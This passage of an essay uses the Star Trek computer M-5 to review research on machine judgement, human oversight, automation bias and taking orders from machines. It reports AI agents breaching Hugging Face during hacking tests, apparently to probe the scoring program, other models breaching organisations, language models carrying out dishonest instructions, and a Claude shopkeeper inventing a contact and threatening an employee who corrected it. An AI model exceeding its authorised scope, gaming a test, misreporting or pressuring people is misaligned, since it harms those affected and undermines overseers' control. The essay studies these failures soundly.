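In all of these studies, somebody else chose the question. The judge had a defendant in front of her, and the players had a list of actions. A captain often has to notice for herself that there is something to decide. M-5 turned towards the ore freighter without being asked what to do about it, and a test that started with "Should you attack this freighter?" would have missed that part of the failure.

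Researchers can also test only what they can score. The evidence is strongest on outcomes they can count, such as missed court dates, but the dispute about judgement matters least there. Because they can't count wise decisions about which losses to accept, the closest studies use ratings, a court's opinion or resemblance to experts.

Even with better scoring, rare cases would be hard to test. Suppose an admiral wants to be 95 percent sure that a machine would mishandle fewer than 1 in 100 false alarms like Petrov's. If each alarm is an independent test, the machine has to get about 300 right in a row, because a machine that failed 1 in 100 times would have about a 5 percent chance of doing that by luck (0.99 to the 300th power is about 0.05). If such an alarm came once a year, the test would take about 300 years.

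Testing with simulated alarms would be quicker, but somebody has to invent them, and the dangerous alarm may be one that nobody thought of. Human officers can't pass this test either, and Starfleet gave Kirk a ship without first making him handle 300 false alarms. People trust a captain in a new situation partly because knowing how people think gives them some idea of what she will do. They have much less idea of what a machine will do. GPT-5.2, for example, behaved very differently depending on whether there was a deadline.

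A superior machine also has to beat the best available person, and these studies mostly compare machines with ordinary professionals. Kleinberg and colleagues' program did better than New York's judges on average, but a few judges may still have been better than the program. Experience made little difference to Grove and colleagues' clinicians, so probably fewer professionals can beat a program than believe they can.

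Machines have most clearly beaten the best people at games. Lamparth and colleagues mention Go, poker and the video game StarCraft II, in which machines have played better than people. The rules are fixed, the program can practise millions of times, and nobody disputes who won.

So it is fair to call some present machines superior at games like these. They are probably superior at predictions too, when there are plenty of records and the result is easy to check, though they may not beat the very best people. On moral advice, the evidence shows that people like what a model writes. In law, one model was more consistent about precedent than 31 judges, which may or may not be a good thing.

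There is no good evidence that any present machine is better than people at command. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether people or machines played better, and Payne's models behaved in ways that would get an officer dismissed, though newer models might do better. M-5's mock battle was more like StarCraft than command because it had a few known ships and a clear winner. A real machine might well win that battle, but Starfleet would still know very little about what the machine would do when it met a freighter.

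## What happens when people command machines

Nobody on the bridge disputes Spock's claim that computers make excellent servants. Most plans for using machines safely assume that he is right and that a person in charge of a machine will catch its mistakes. If both assumptions are true, Starfleet could have given Kirk a working off switch and had M-5's speed without its attacks. Researchers have tested both assumptions, and the evidence for them is weaker than most people expect.

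### What a person adds to a better machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, a machine alone, and the two together. People with a machine did better than people alone by 0.64 of a standard deviation, enough to lift an average performer above nearly three quarters of those working without help. But the pairs did 0.23 of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two working alone.

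The average combines two opposite results. In one set of tasks, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the machine with 73 percent and the two together with 69 percent, so the machine did better alone. With photographs of birds, people scored 81 percent, the machine 73 percent and the pair 90 percent. The other experiments followed the same pattern. Where people were better alone than the machine, the pair beat both by 0.46, and where the machine was better alone, the pair fell short of it by 0.54.

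In more than 95 percent of these systems, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the machine at a task are also better at knowing when to ignore it. Someone who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one can't tell which of the machine's answers to reject. This is a problem for a plan to keep Kirk in charge of M-5, because if the machine is superior, Kirk is by definition worse at the task.

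Most of those experiments used older kinds of program. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, and had AI agents do most of the searching and reading. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, since few researchers had tested the AI alone, and the agents may have misread some papers. Still, the results match the earlier ones, which came from an almost entirely separate set of studies.

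The standard is strict. An organisation often doesn't know beforehand whether its staff or its machine will do better, and picking the higher of two noisy scores afterwards makes the standard slightly too high. The results also varied widely. Most of the earlier tasks involved choosing from a fixed list. When people had to create something, such as a piece of writing, the pairs gained 0.19, though that could be chance. In the newer studies, pairs did better when they divided the work. A captain who looked after the crew while M-5 set the course might therefore be more useful than one who reviewed every turn, although nobody has shown that dividing the work caused the improvement.

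### The judges who gained by overriding

A person can improve on a machine that is better than she is if she knows when it is wrong. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) looked for such people among 62 bail judges in a large American city. An algorithm gave each defendant a risk score and recommended release or jail, and the judges were free to ignore it. Across 37,855 cases, they jailed 12 percent of the defendants it would have released and released 54 percent of those it would have jailed.

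A judge who jails more people than the algorithm would may just be more cautious, which doesn't make her worse at predicting. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80 defendants in 100, they asked how many of the 80 the algorithm rated least risky would have missed court or faced a new arrest. She had jailed some of those 80, so Angelova and colleagues estimated what they would have done from differences between lenient and strict judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues had in New York.

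About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. An estimated 69 percent of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to jail. Of the defendants they released, 15.9 percent committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if everybody had been released. On average, then, the judges jailed people who were less risky than the ones they released.

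The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, for similar-looking defendants, and were no more experienced. They seem to have done better because of how they used information that the algorithm did not use. In a survey, the better judges reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, and the worse ones reported giving more weight to demographic factors such as race.

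The worse judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. Some had just heard a case in which police had arrested a different defendant for a serious violent crime while he awaited trial. Over their next few work periods, their release rate fell by as much as 12 percentage points, according to a graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The better judges showed no such drop.

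Suppose one judge releases a man whom the algorithm would jail, because he missed court through drug use and she can make treatment a condition of his release. Another judge jails a man whom the algorithm would release, because yesterday's case frightened her. Both would say that they had looked past the score and considered the person. But only the first judge acted on a fact about the man that the algorithm had missed, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, while the second was reacting to a different defendant.

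Skill at overriding also seems to last. A judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half fairly well. A court could in principle let only the proven judges overrule the algorithm, but it couldn't pick them by their experience or law degrees. Police work was the only part of their background that predicted skill, and judges who had done it were less likely to be in the better group. The court would instead need hundreds of decisions from each judge, with outcomes that somebody could check. No admiral has fought enough battles to provide a record like that. The law also required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, whereas an admiral has several aims at once, so her overrides would be harder to evaluate.

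### Watching a machine that is usually right

The judges disagreed with their machine, but in other jobs the danger is that people stop checking the machine's work. This is called automation bias. The psychologist Linda Skitka, with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, published the classic experiment on it in 1999. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes in detail what appears to be the same study.

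Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft. They kept a target centred with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half also had a computer aid that told them when to press. They knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid missed 6 and gave a wrong instruction in another 6.

Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the 6 events it missed (41 percent), compared with 0.18 (3 percent) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its 6 wrong instructions (about 65 percent), even though the gauges in front of them were correct.

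The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that it gave correct instructions about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. But those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more mistakes.

In a simulator study described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all the trained pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. Afterwards, they said that such a warning would not be enough on its own to diagnose a fire.

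The aid helped the students overall, though people who cite their mistakes seldom mention this. Students with it handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for those without. They gained about 11 on the 88 events where it worked and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. If their habits had stayed the same, the aid would have helped overall as long as it failed in fewer than about one event in five. These figures count every event equally, though, and resetting a gauge matters much less than sparing a freighter. The experiment gives no reason to throw the machine away, but it shows that a person watching a good machine is a poor safeguard against the rare failures she is there to catch.

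Skitka also tried some remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member, telling students they must check every instruction, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each one made no measurable difference. Students taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of the 6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they overlooked just as many events.

Students in a laboratory have little at stake, but soldiers make such mistakes too. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes American air defence among its case studies. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

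### Commanders in name only

An officer who has stopped checking the machine is in command only in name, which is the worry behind James Johnson's *The AI Commander Problem* (2023). Johnson doubted that machines could orient themselves in war. Writing for the European Leadership Network, he describes a slippery slope in which people come to seem like the weak point in a fast war, ending in "a de facto AI commander". In his book *The AI Commander* (2024), he predicts that AI will probably become a strategic actor in war "whether by conscious choice or inadvertently".

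Sparrow and Henschke expected good advice to take on the force of an order, and a lack of time makes that more likely. Suppose M-5 lists three targets and the officer has forty seconds to choose. Everything she knows about them comes from M-5's sensors, and she approves the first on the list. She is free to refuse, but she has only that information on which to base a refusal.

Fear of blame also pushes her to follow the machine. In Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, some American bail judges received recommendations in certain cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in borderline cases. Albright thinks recommendations may change how much blame a judge risks, because the judge can point to the algorithm if a released defendant commits a crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations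 When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to jail high-risk defendants. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little. An officer who loses a ship after overruling M-5 will similarly have more to explain than one who agreed with it.

One way to test whether a supervisor is in command of M-5 is to slip in some false recommendations and see whether she catches them. Airports test their screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. Counting how often she overrules the machine is a worse test. If M-5 is right 99 times in 100, a good supervisor will hardly ever overrule it, and one who does so to prove that she is awake will do harm.

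### Laws that require a person

Many governments require human oversight without any such test. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, and others require that officials keep their discretion. A few call for "meaningful" oversight, which roughly means that the overseer can disagree with the machine, understands how it works and considers other information. Green found little evidence that people can reliably do what any of these policies require. For instance, explanations of a machine's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

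He also objects that oversight makes bad machines look acceptable. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a clearly incorrect match by facial recognition software. Their chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detectives became part of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the software's mistake, and the people who had chosen the software could keep using it.

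Green would require a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and win public approval before using the algorithm. People would then exercise their judgement when they have time and data, which seems much more promising than asking an official to second-guess the machine case by case. But approval beforehand can't catch a fault that appears only later, and a careful committee might well have approved M-5 after the mock attack.

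The European Union still relies heavily on human overseers. Article 14 of its AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. For some uses of biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

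These rules do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act also exempts military systems, so it would not cover M-5.

Skitka's results give Article 14 some support, since teaching people about automation bias was the only remedy that helped. Adding a second crew member made no difference, but he sat beside the first and had arithmetic to do. Two people who check a match separately may do better.

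The best argument for Article 14 is that a person who makes the average decision slightly worse may still be worth having if she prevents a rare disaster. This is consistent with everything the experiments found. Suppose a railway supervisor's needless interventions add ten minutes of delay a day, but once in twenty years she stops a train from entering an occupied tunnel. Few passengers would want her dismissed, even though a study of a few hundred ordinary journeys would record only the delays.

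Stopping a machine also takes less skill than improving its decisions. A person doesn't need to be a better tactician than M-5 to see that it shouldn't destroy a harmless freighter. Article 14 also puts part of the duty on the designer. Even an alert operator needs a way to turn the machine off, which Kirk didn't have with M-5.

### Machines that obey too well

A working switch protects people when a machine does something its commander didn't want, but not when the commander wants something wrong.

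Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave people tasks in which they could earn more by cheating. In one, participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95 percent of those who reported their own rolls were honest. Others had a machine report the rolls and chose its goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, and only 12 to 16 percent of them were honest. They could ask for profit without telling the machine to lie.

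That is a problem for the view that people stay in control as long as they set the goals. An admiral who asks for a quick victory without checking how the machine plans to win may get a massacre she would never have explicitly ordered.

Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions for either a human agent or a language model. People did not always request more cheating from the machine than from a person, but the models were far more likely than the human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Adding a task-specific prohibition reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Newer models may refuse more often, but a task-specific prohibition works only if someone has anticipated that kind of cheating.

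A dishonest employer has always needed clerks to go along with him, and some have refused. Brecht's general had the same problem with soldiers, because they could think. A machine that always obeys removes this obstacle, and the more efficient it is, the more harm a bad master can do with it.

### Machines that exceed their orders

In 2026, several developers reported the opposite failure. While OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An August 2026 investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test's scoring program worked.

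The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. An overseer who doesn't know what a machine is doing can make little use of the ability to stop it.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

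These cases show that an agent may pursue its task by means that nobody allowed. Mission command allows a lieutenant that kind of initiative only because he knows what his colonel would accept. The cases don't show how often agents exceed their orders in everyday work. The break-ins happened during hacking tests, where an agent's task is to attack something, and in Anthropic's case, people had set up the tests wrongly.

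People also successfully controlled a machine when OpenAI decided to shelve its model. They made the decision before the release, after seeing test results, and didn't have to catch a bad action as it happened. This is closer to what Green recommends than to the situation of an officer with forty seconds to decide.

### When a good subordinate refuses

Fixing one of these failures could make the other worse. If developers train a machine to follow instructions more strictly, it may falsify accounts more readily when told to. If they train it to act on its own view of what is right, it may exceed its orders for the good of humanity, which is roughly what M-5 thought it was doing.

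A soldier must refuse a plainly unlawful order, such as an order to shoot prisoners, but refusing doesn't entitle him to command the company. A machine could have the same narrow permission. It would openly decline, explain why, and do nothing else. Its commander could then reconsider, appeal to someone above her, or carry out the order herself and answer for it. If the machine pretended to comply or locked her out, it would take that decision away from her.

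So a good subordinate, human or machine, must sometimes refuse an order. But refusing can also do harm. If M-5 is steering through a minefield and declines to make the next turn, the ship may hit a mine. In a task like that, it should object before it starts or keep the ship safe until somebody else can take the helm. A machine may also refuse wrongly, as when it mistakes unusual but honest accounts for fraud.

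The number of ships a machine runs also matters. A lieutenant who refuses an order is a useful check on his colonel, who can still turn to another lieutenant. If M-5 runs every ship in the fleet and refuses the same order on all of them, it has a veto over the government. In practice the veto might belong to Daystrom, since he would have trained M-5 to refuse some orders and not others. Starfleet should find out which orders those are before the ships sail, and keep enough officers who can run the ships without M-5.

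## What happens when machines command people

Spock had served under M-5 for only a few hours when he said he had no wish to serve under a computer. Researchers have since had people take orders from machines for longer than that, and companies have used software to direct many workers. These people sometimes refuse, but they comply more often than Spock's remark would suggest.

### Obeying a robot

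*Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013), a University of Manitoba study, tested whether a robot could keep people renaming computer files by hand after they wanted to stop. The experimenter was a person in a lab coat for some participants and a small, childlike robot called Jim for others. Jim sat on a desk and waved its hands as it urged them on, while a researcher in the next room secretly controlled the robot. The session ended after 80 minutes, or sooner if the participant objected five times despite the urging.

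According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study suggests that you will obey your future robot boss*, 86 percent of participants commanded by a person obeyed, compared with 46 percent of those commanded by a robot. The people who obeyed the robot spent 80 minutes on pointless work, although the researchers had told them twice that they could quit at any time. Some may have been obeying the university, because people sometimes attributed the robot's authority to a person. Others thought the robot might be malfunctioning when it asked for something odd.

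In *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) ran a series of similar experiments, and again about half of the participants kept working for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. The robot's body and how autonomous it seemed made no detectable difference. Its perceived status as an authority may have mattered more. *Authoritative Robots* points out that robots in such studies have to get that status from people, who introduce them as the experimenter or connect them with a human authority. M-5 likewise got its command from Starfleet. The experiments don't show that anyone would obey a robot that people hadn't given authority.

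Military training might make people more willing to obey a machine that their superiors have put in charge. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) describes an experiment on this with 60 civilians and 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy. They practised finding hostile vehicles in blurry radar images while a coach gave them feedback. The first four times they asked to move on to the test, the coach urged them to keep practising, and by the fourth time it called this "absolutely essential". The table shows how long, on average, they kept practising after first asking to move on.

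| Coach | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 21.5 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Nao, a small humanoid robot | 9.6 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| A modified Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner | 9.8 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall | not tested | 7.8 minutes |

The cadets complied with the robots for about as long as the civilians did, and a bigger robot didn't increase compliance. People worked about as carefully under a robot as under a person, but they stopped much sooner under a robot. Several complained afterwards that their coach's feedback hadn't helped them learn. Unhelpful feedback is a good reason to ignore any coach, but they may have forgiven it more easily in a person.

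None of these robots was a superior machine. The people renaming files had no reason to think Jim knew better than they did when to stop. The experiments therefore show how much people obey a machine just because it has been put in charge, when it has no good record.

The University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* describes a study in which a humanoid robot, Pepper, was less persuasive when researchers presented it as an authority than as a helpful peer. Shane Saunderson, one of the researchers, suggests in the university's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* that people may not have seen the robot as a legitimate authority, or may have felt threatened by it.

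This seems to conflict with Skitka's experiment, in which students often followed a cockpit aid's wrong instructions. But those students wanted to press the right button and took the instructions as information about the aircraft. The file renamers already knew what they wanted to do, and the robot was urging them to do something else. People seem to believe a machine more readily than they obey it or, in philosophers' terms, to grant it theoretical authority more readily than practical authority.

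### An order to cut a parent's pay

Lukas Lanz, Roman Briker and Fabiola Gerpott ran four experiments with 1,701 people to test orders that were unethical rather than just tedious. In the first, participants played a personnel officer who had to recommend a pay cut for Jamie Williams, a single parent earning $38,500. After they named a figure, their supervisor told them to cut the salary by $4,151, saying that single parents miss more work. Half the participants had a human supervisor, and half had an AI program called CompNet. Either supervisor would judge their performance and decide on their promotion.

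On average, people moved 31 percent of the way from their own figure towards a human supervisor's, and 24 percent of the way towards CompNet's. Someone who first proposed a cut of $1,000 would end at about $1,980 under the human supervisor and $1,760 under the AI. In the last experiment, participants believed they were setting a real person's bonus. The supervisor wanted to give a single parent 8 cents, when the average bonus was supposedly 50 cents. People moved 40 percent of the way towards that figure for a human supervisor and 29 percent for an AI.

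Another experiment varied how the human supervisor was described. People moved 26 percent of the way for a supervisor described as poor at empathy and planning, about the same as the 27 percent they moved for the AI. They moved 42 percent for one described as compassionate and far-sighted. So part of the resistance to a machine may be resistance to any boss who seems cold. That can't be the whole explanation, because describing the AI as able to feel emotions made people rate its mind more highly but didn't make them more obedient.

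McCoy thought that compassion was what machines lacked. Here, a boss's reputation for compassion made people more willing to carry out a cruel order.

If a machine tells its staff to do something wrong, their reluctance to obey it is a safeguard. Köbis and colleagues found that language models carried out dishonest instructions far more often than people did, so in this one respect a firm with an AI boss and human staff might be safer than one with a human boss and AI staff. But the safeguard is weak, since people still moved about a quarter of the way towards the unfair cut.

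People's resistance to machine orders may also not be selective. Lanz and colleagues gave only unethical instructions, so we can't tell from their study whether people resisted CompNet because the order was wrong or because a machine gave it. The Manitoba participants and the cadets resisted robots whose orders were at worst boring, which suggests a general reluctance. If 95 of a machine's 100 orders are sound and its crew ignores half of the 100 at random, the crew will block, on average, 19 sound orders for every bad one.

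### Letting the robot make the plan

Many people prefer to let a machine decide when its orders help them do something they already want to do. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) had participants build a Lego model with a human assistant and a large wheeled robot. The work consisted of fetching and assembling kits of parts. In one version the participant assigned every task, in another the participant chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest, and in the third the robot assigned every task.

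In a study by Gombolay and colleagues, people preferred to leave the whole decision to the robot. Gombolay and colleagues had expected them to like sharing the decision best and having no control least. The more people controlled, the worse the team worked and the less they wanted to work with the robot again. They also tended to give themselves too much of the work.

In a second experiment, a person with the same abilities took the robot's place. Participants valued the human teammate more than the robot. But giving a robot authority over the plan raised its value to them more than giving a person that authority did.

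This is close to Raz's case of the helmsman who follows a better chart, and people seem to like it. But the robot couldn't dock anyone's pay, and the participant was still officially the team's leader. A worker whose pay depended on the robot's evaluation might feel differently about the same schedule.

People are also less forgiving of machines. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less willing to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake. M-5's crew might therefore stop trusting it after it lost one ship in ten years, yet still trust a captain who had lost three.

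*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seems to show that ordinary people rely more on advice when they think it came from an algorithm than when they think it came from a person. In six experiments, people made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. Reliance was measured by how far they moved towards the advice. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result.

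The two findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants had not first watched the algorithm fail, and they could take as much of its advice as they liked. Their preference for algorithms weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, a choice closer to the one Dietvorst and colleagues gave their participants. Consistent with this, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly.

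So some of the dislike of machines is a dislike of having no say. Starfleet could let the crew shift M-5's course by two degrees. They would rarely do much damage and might accept the machine more readily. But if their changes never affected where the ship went, Starfleet would be winning their acceptance by giving them a false sense of control.

### A hearing before a machine

A court's orders are binding, and courts depend on people seeing them as fair. In two experiments by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, members of the public rated legal proceedings before a human judge as fairer than those before an AI judge.

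The researchers then varied how the court treated the person before it. A hearing made the AI's proceedings seem fairer, and so did a decision people could understand. With these improvements, an AI court could seem almost as fair as a human court that lacked them. A human judge can also hold a hearing and explain her decision, so this compares a good machine court with a poor human one. The comparison is still relevant where courts are so overloaded that many people get neither a hearing nor an explanation.

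People's preference for the human judge had more to do with whether she would reach the right result and consider the case thoroughly than with whether she would understand the litigant's point of view. If that is right, most of this preference is a belief about performance, and a good enough record could change it. The preference supports the argument from dignity less than one would expect. However, the participants only read about these courts, and someone whose own liberty was at stake might care more about being understood.

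A hearing before a machine must also be able to change the result. Otherwise it gives people only the appearance of control, and those who rate the court as fair are mistaken.

### Working for software

Sparrow and Henschke, who predicted that machines would come to command soldiers, pointed out that software already directs people in warehouses. In delivery work, too, an app offers the job, sets the route, times the trip and collects the customer's rating.

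Kathleen Griesbach and colleagues surveyed 955 American food delivery workers and interviewed 55 for a study published in 2019. All the companies they studied used algorithms to assign and evaluate work, but Instacart, which delivers groceries, regulated workers' time and activities much more strictly than the others. The researchers called this "algorithmic despotism". Workers at the other companies were also directed by software, so being directed by software does not seem to be the whole complaint.

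The best-documented problem in Amazon's warehouses is the pace of work. Documents that The Verge published in 2019 described a system that tracked each worker's productivity and could generate warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input, though Amazon said that supervisors could override it. In Beth Gutelius and Sanjay Pinto's 2023 survey of 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers, 41 percent said they had been injured on the job. The survey can't show how many of those injuries would have happened under a human foreman with the same targets.

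Workers fought over pace and monitoring long before computers, when people did the timing and set the targets. In 1911, moulders at the Watertown Arsenal in Massachusetts went on strike after a man with a stopwatch began timing their work, and Congress later restricted such time studies in government arsenals.

Another complaint is that workers have no real way to appeal. In 2021 Stephen Normandin, who delivered parcels for Amazon in Phoenix, told Bloomberg that the company had dismissed him by automated email over problems he couldn't control, such as locked apartment complexes. When he contested the decision, he got more automated replies. A human manager can also ignore an appeal, but she at least understands how a locked gate can prevent a delivery.

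In four experiments published in 2024, Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek tried to separate the effect of being monitored by a machine from the effect of being monitored at all. Participants monitored by an algorithm generally felt less autonomous and criticised the surveillance more than those monitored by a person. In one experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre, and they were less inclined to resist the algorithm if its purpose was to help them improve and not to judge them. Other researchers have found that people accept tracking by a machine more readily than tracking by a person, because a machine seems less judgemental. Both results suggest that whether people prefer a machine depends partly on whether they think it is judging them.

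Nobody seems to have measured how much of workers' resentment comes from taking orders from a machine. The experiments suggest that some of it does, since people obeyed robots less than they obeyed humans who made the same requests. At work, the best-supported complaints are about injuries, targets, constant monitoring and dismissals that nobody will discuss. A firm could fix most of these problems without replacing the software, and replacing it with foremen might fix none of them. Working conditions therefore seem likely to explain more of the resentment than machine command does.

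The two are hard to separate completely, because software makes bad conditions easier to impose. A foreman with a stopwatch can time only a few people in a morning, while a program can time everyone in the building all day without having to face them.

### A shop run by Claude

An app usually applies rules and targets that a company has chosen. In a 2025 trial, Anthropic gave its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 more freedom, letting it run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and asked staff from Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company that helped with the trial, to restock the shelves.

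The shop lost money. The model once referred to a conversation about restocking with somebody called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, the model threatened to find somebody else to do the restocking.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 is now an old model, so the trial is weak evidence of how well a current one would run a shop. The exchange is still useful because the model, acting as a manager, threatened a worker who had given it correct information, as human managers also do. The employee could laugh about it because Andon Labs paid him and he was helping with an experiment. If the model had controlled his wages, he might have said nothing about Sarah, and the shop would have kept relying on a delivery that nobody had arranged.

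### California's limit on dismissal

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the No Robo Bosses Act. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) explains that from 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer who relies "primarily" on one, a term the Act doesn't define, must have a person corroborate the result and must tell the worker in writing. If the reviewer can't corroborate the result, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it.

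TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) says that the reviewer must provide their own evidence. The rule National Law Review describes is weaker, because the reviewer may use the same data as the system. Under that rule, if the system recommends dismissing a packer for missing her target on nine days out of ten, the reviewer can confirm that she missed it nine times and approve the dismissal without asking whether anybody could meet that target safely.

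Bias would also be hard to catch this way. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* suggests complaints from Meta employees may have helped prompt the laws. The employees said that in choosing whom to lay off, the company's AI tools had "disproportionately selected" people who had taken medical leave. A reviewer with one employee's file might find nothing wrong, because the pattern would show up only across hundreds of files.

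Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. It would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including job assignments and promotions, and protected independent contractors as well as employees, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Many delivery drivers are contractors, so the Act leaves out some of the people software controls most closely. From January 2027, a separate surveillance law bans workplace tools that use AI to infer people's emotions or collect data from their nervous systems, with an exception for safety.

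The Act lets a computer give every order of the working day, as long as a person takes part in punishing those who disobey. Himma similarly distinguished being right from having a right to punish. The worker's protection is modest. Her employer's notice must include a contact for more information, and she can ask for a description of her own data, but neither is an appeal to somebody who can reverse the decision.

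### Accepting a commander and owing it obedience

That people accept a machine's orders doesn't show that they ought to. The people who renamed files for Jim had no obligation to obey, and the researchers had told them so. A driver may follow an app's orders for ten hours because his rent is due on Friday, in which case his obedience is better evidence that he needs the money than that the app has a right to command him.

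Refusing to follow a machine can also be a mistake. If a nurse is more shocked by a program's 2 serious errors a year than by a colleague's 5, and so goes back to relying on the colleague, her patients will suffer more serious errors.

A fairer test of acceptance is whether people would still accept the machine if they knew its record, could refuse without losing their livelihood, and could get a bad decision reversed. Gombolay and colleagues' Lego builders might well pass, since they had tried making the plan themselves and liked it less. The driver's acceptance can't be tested this way until he has another source of income.
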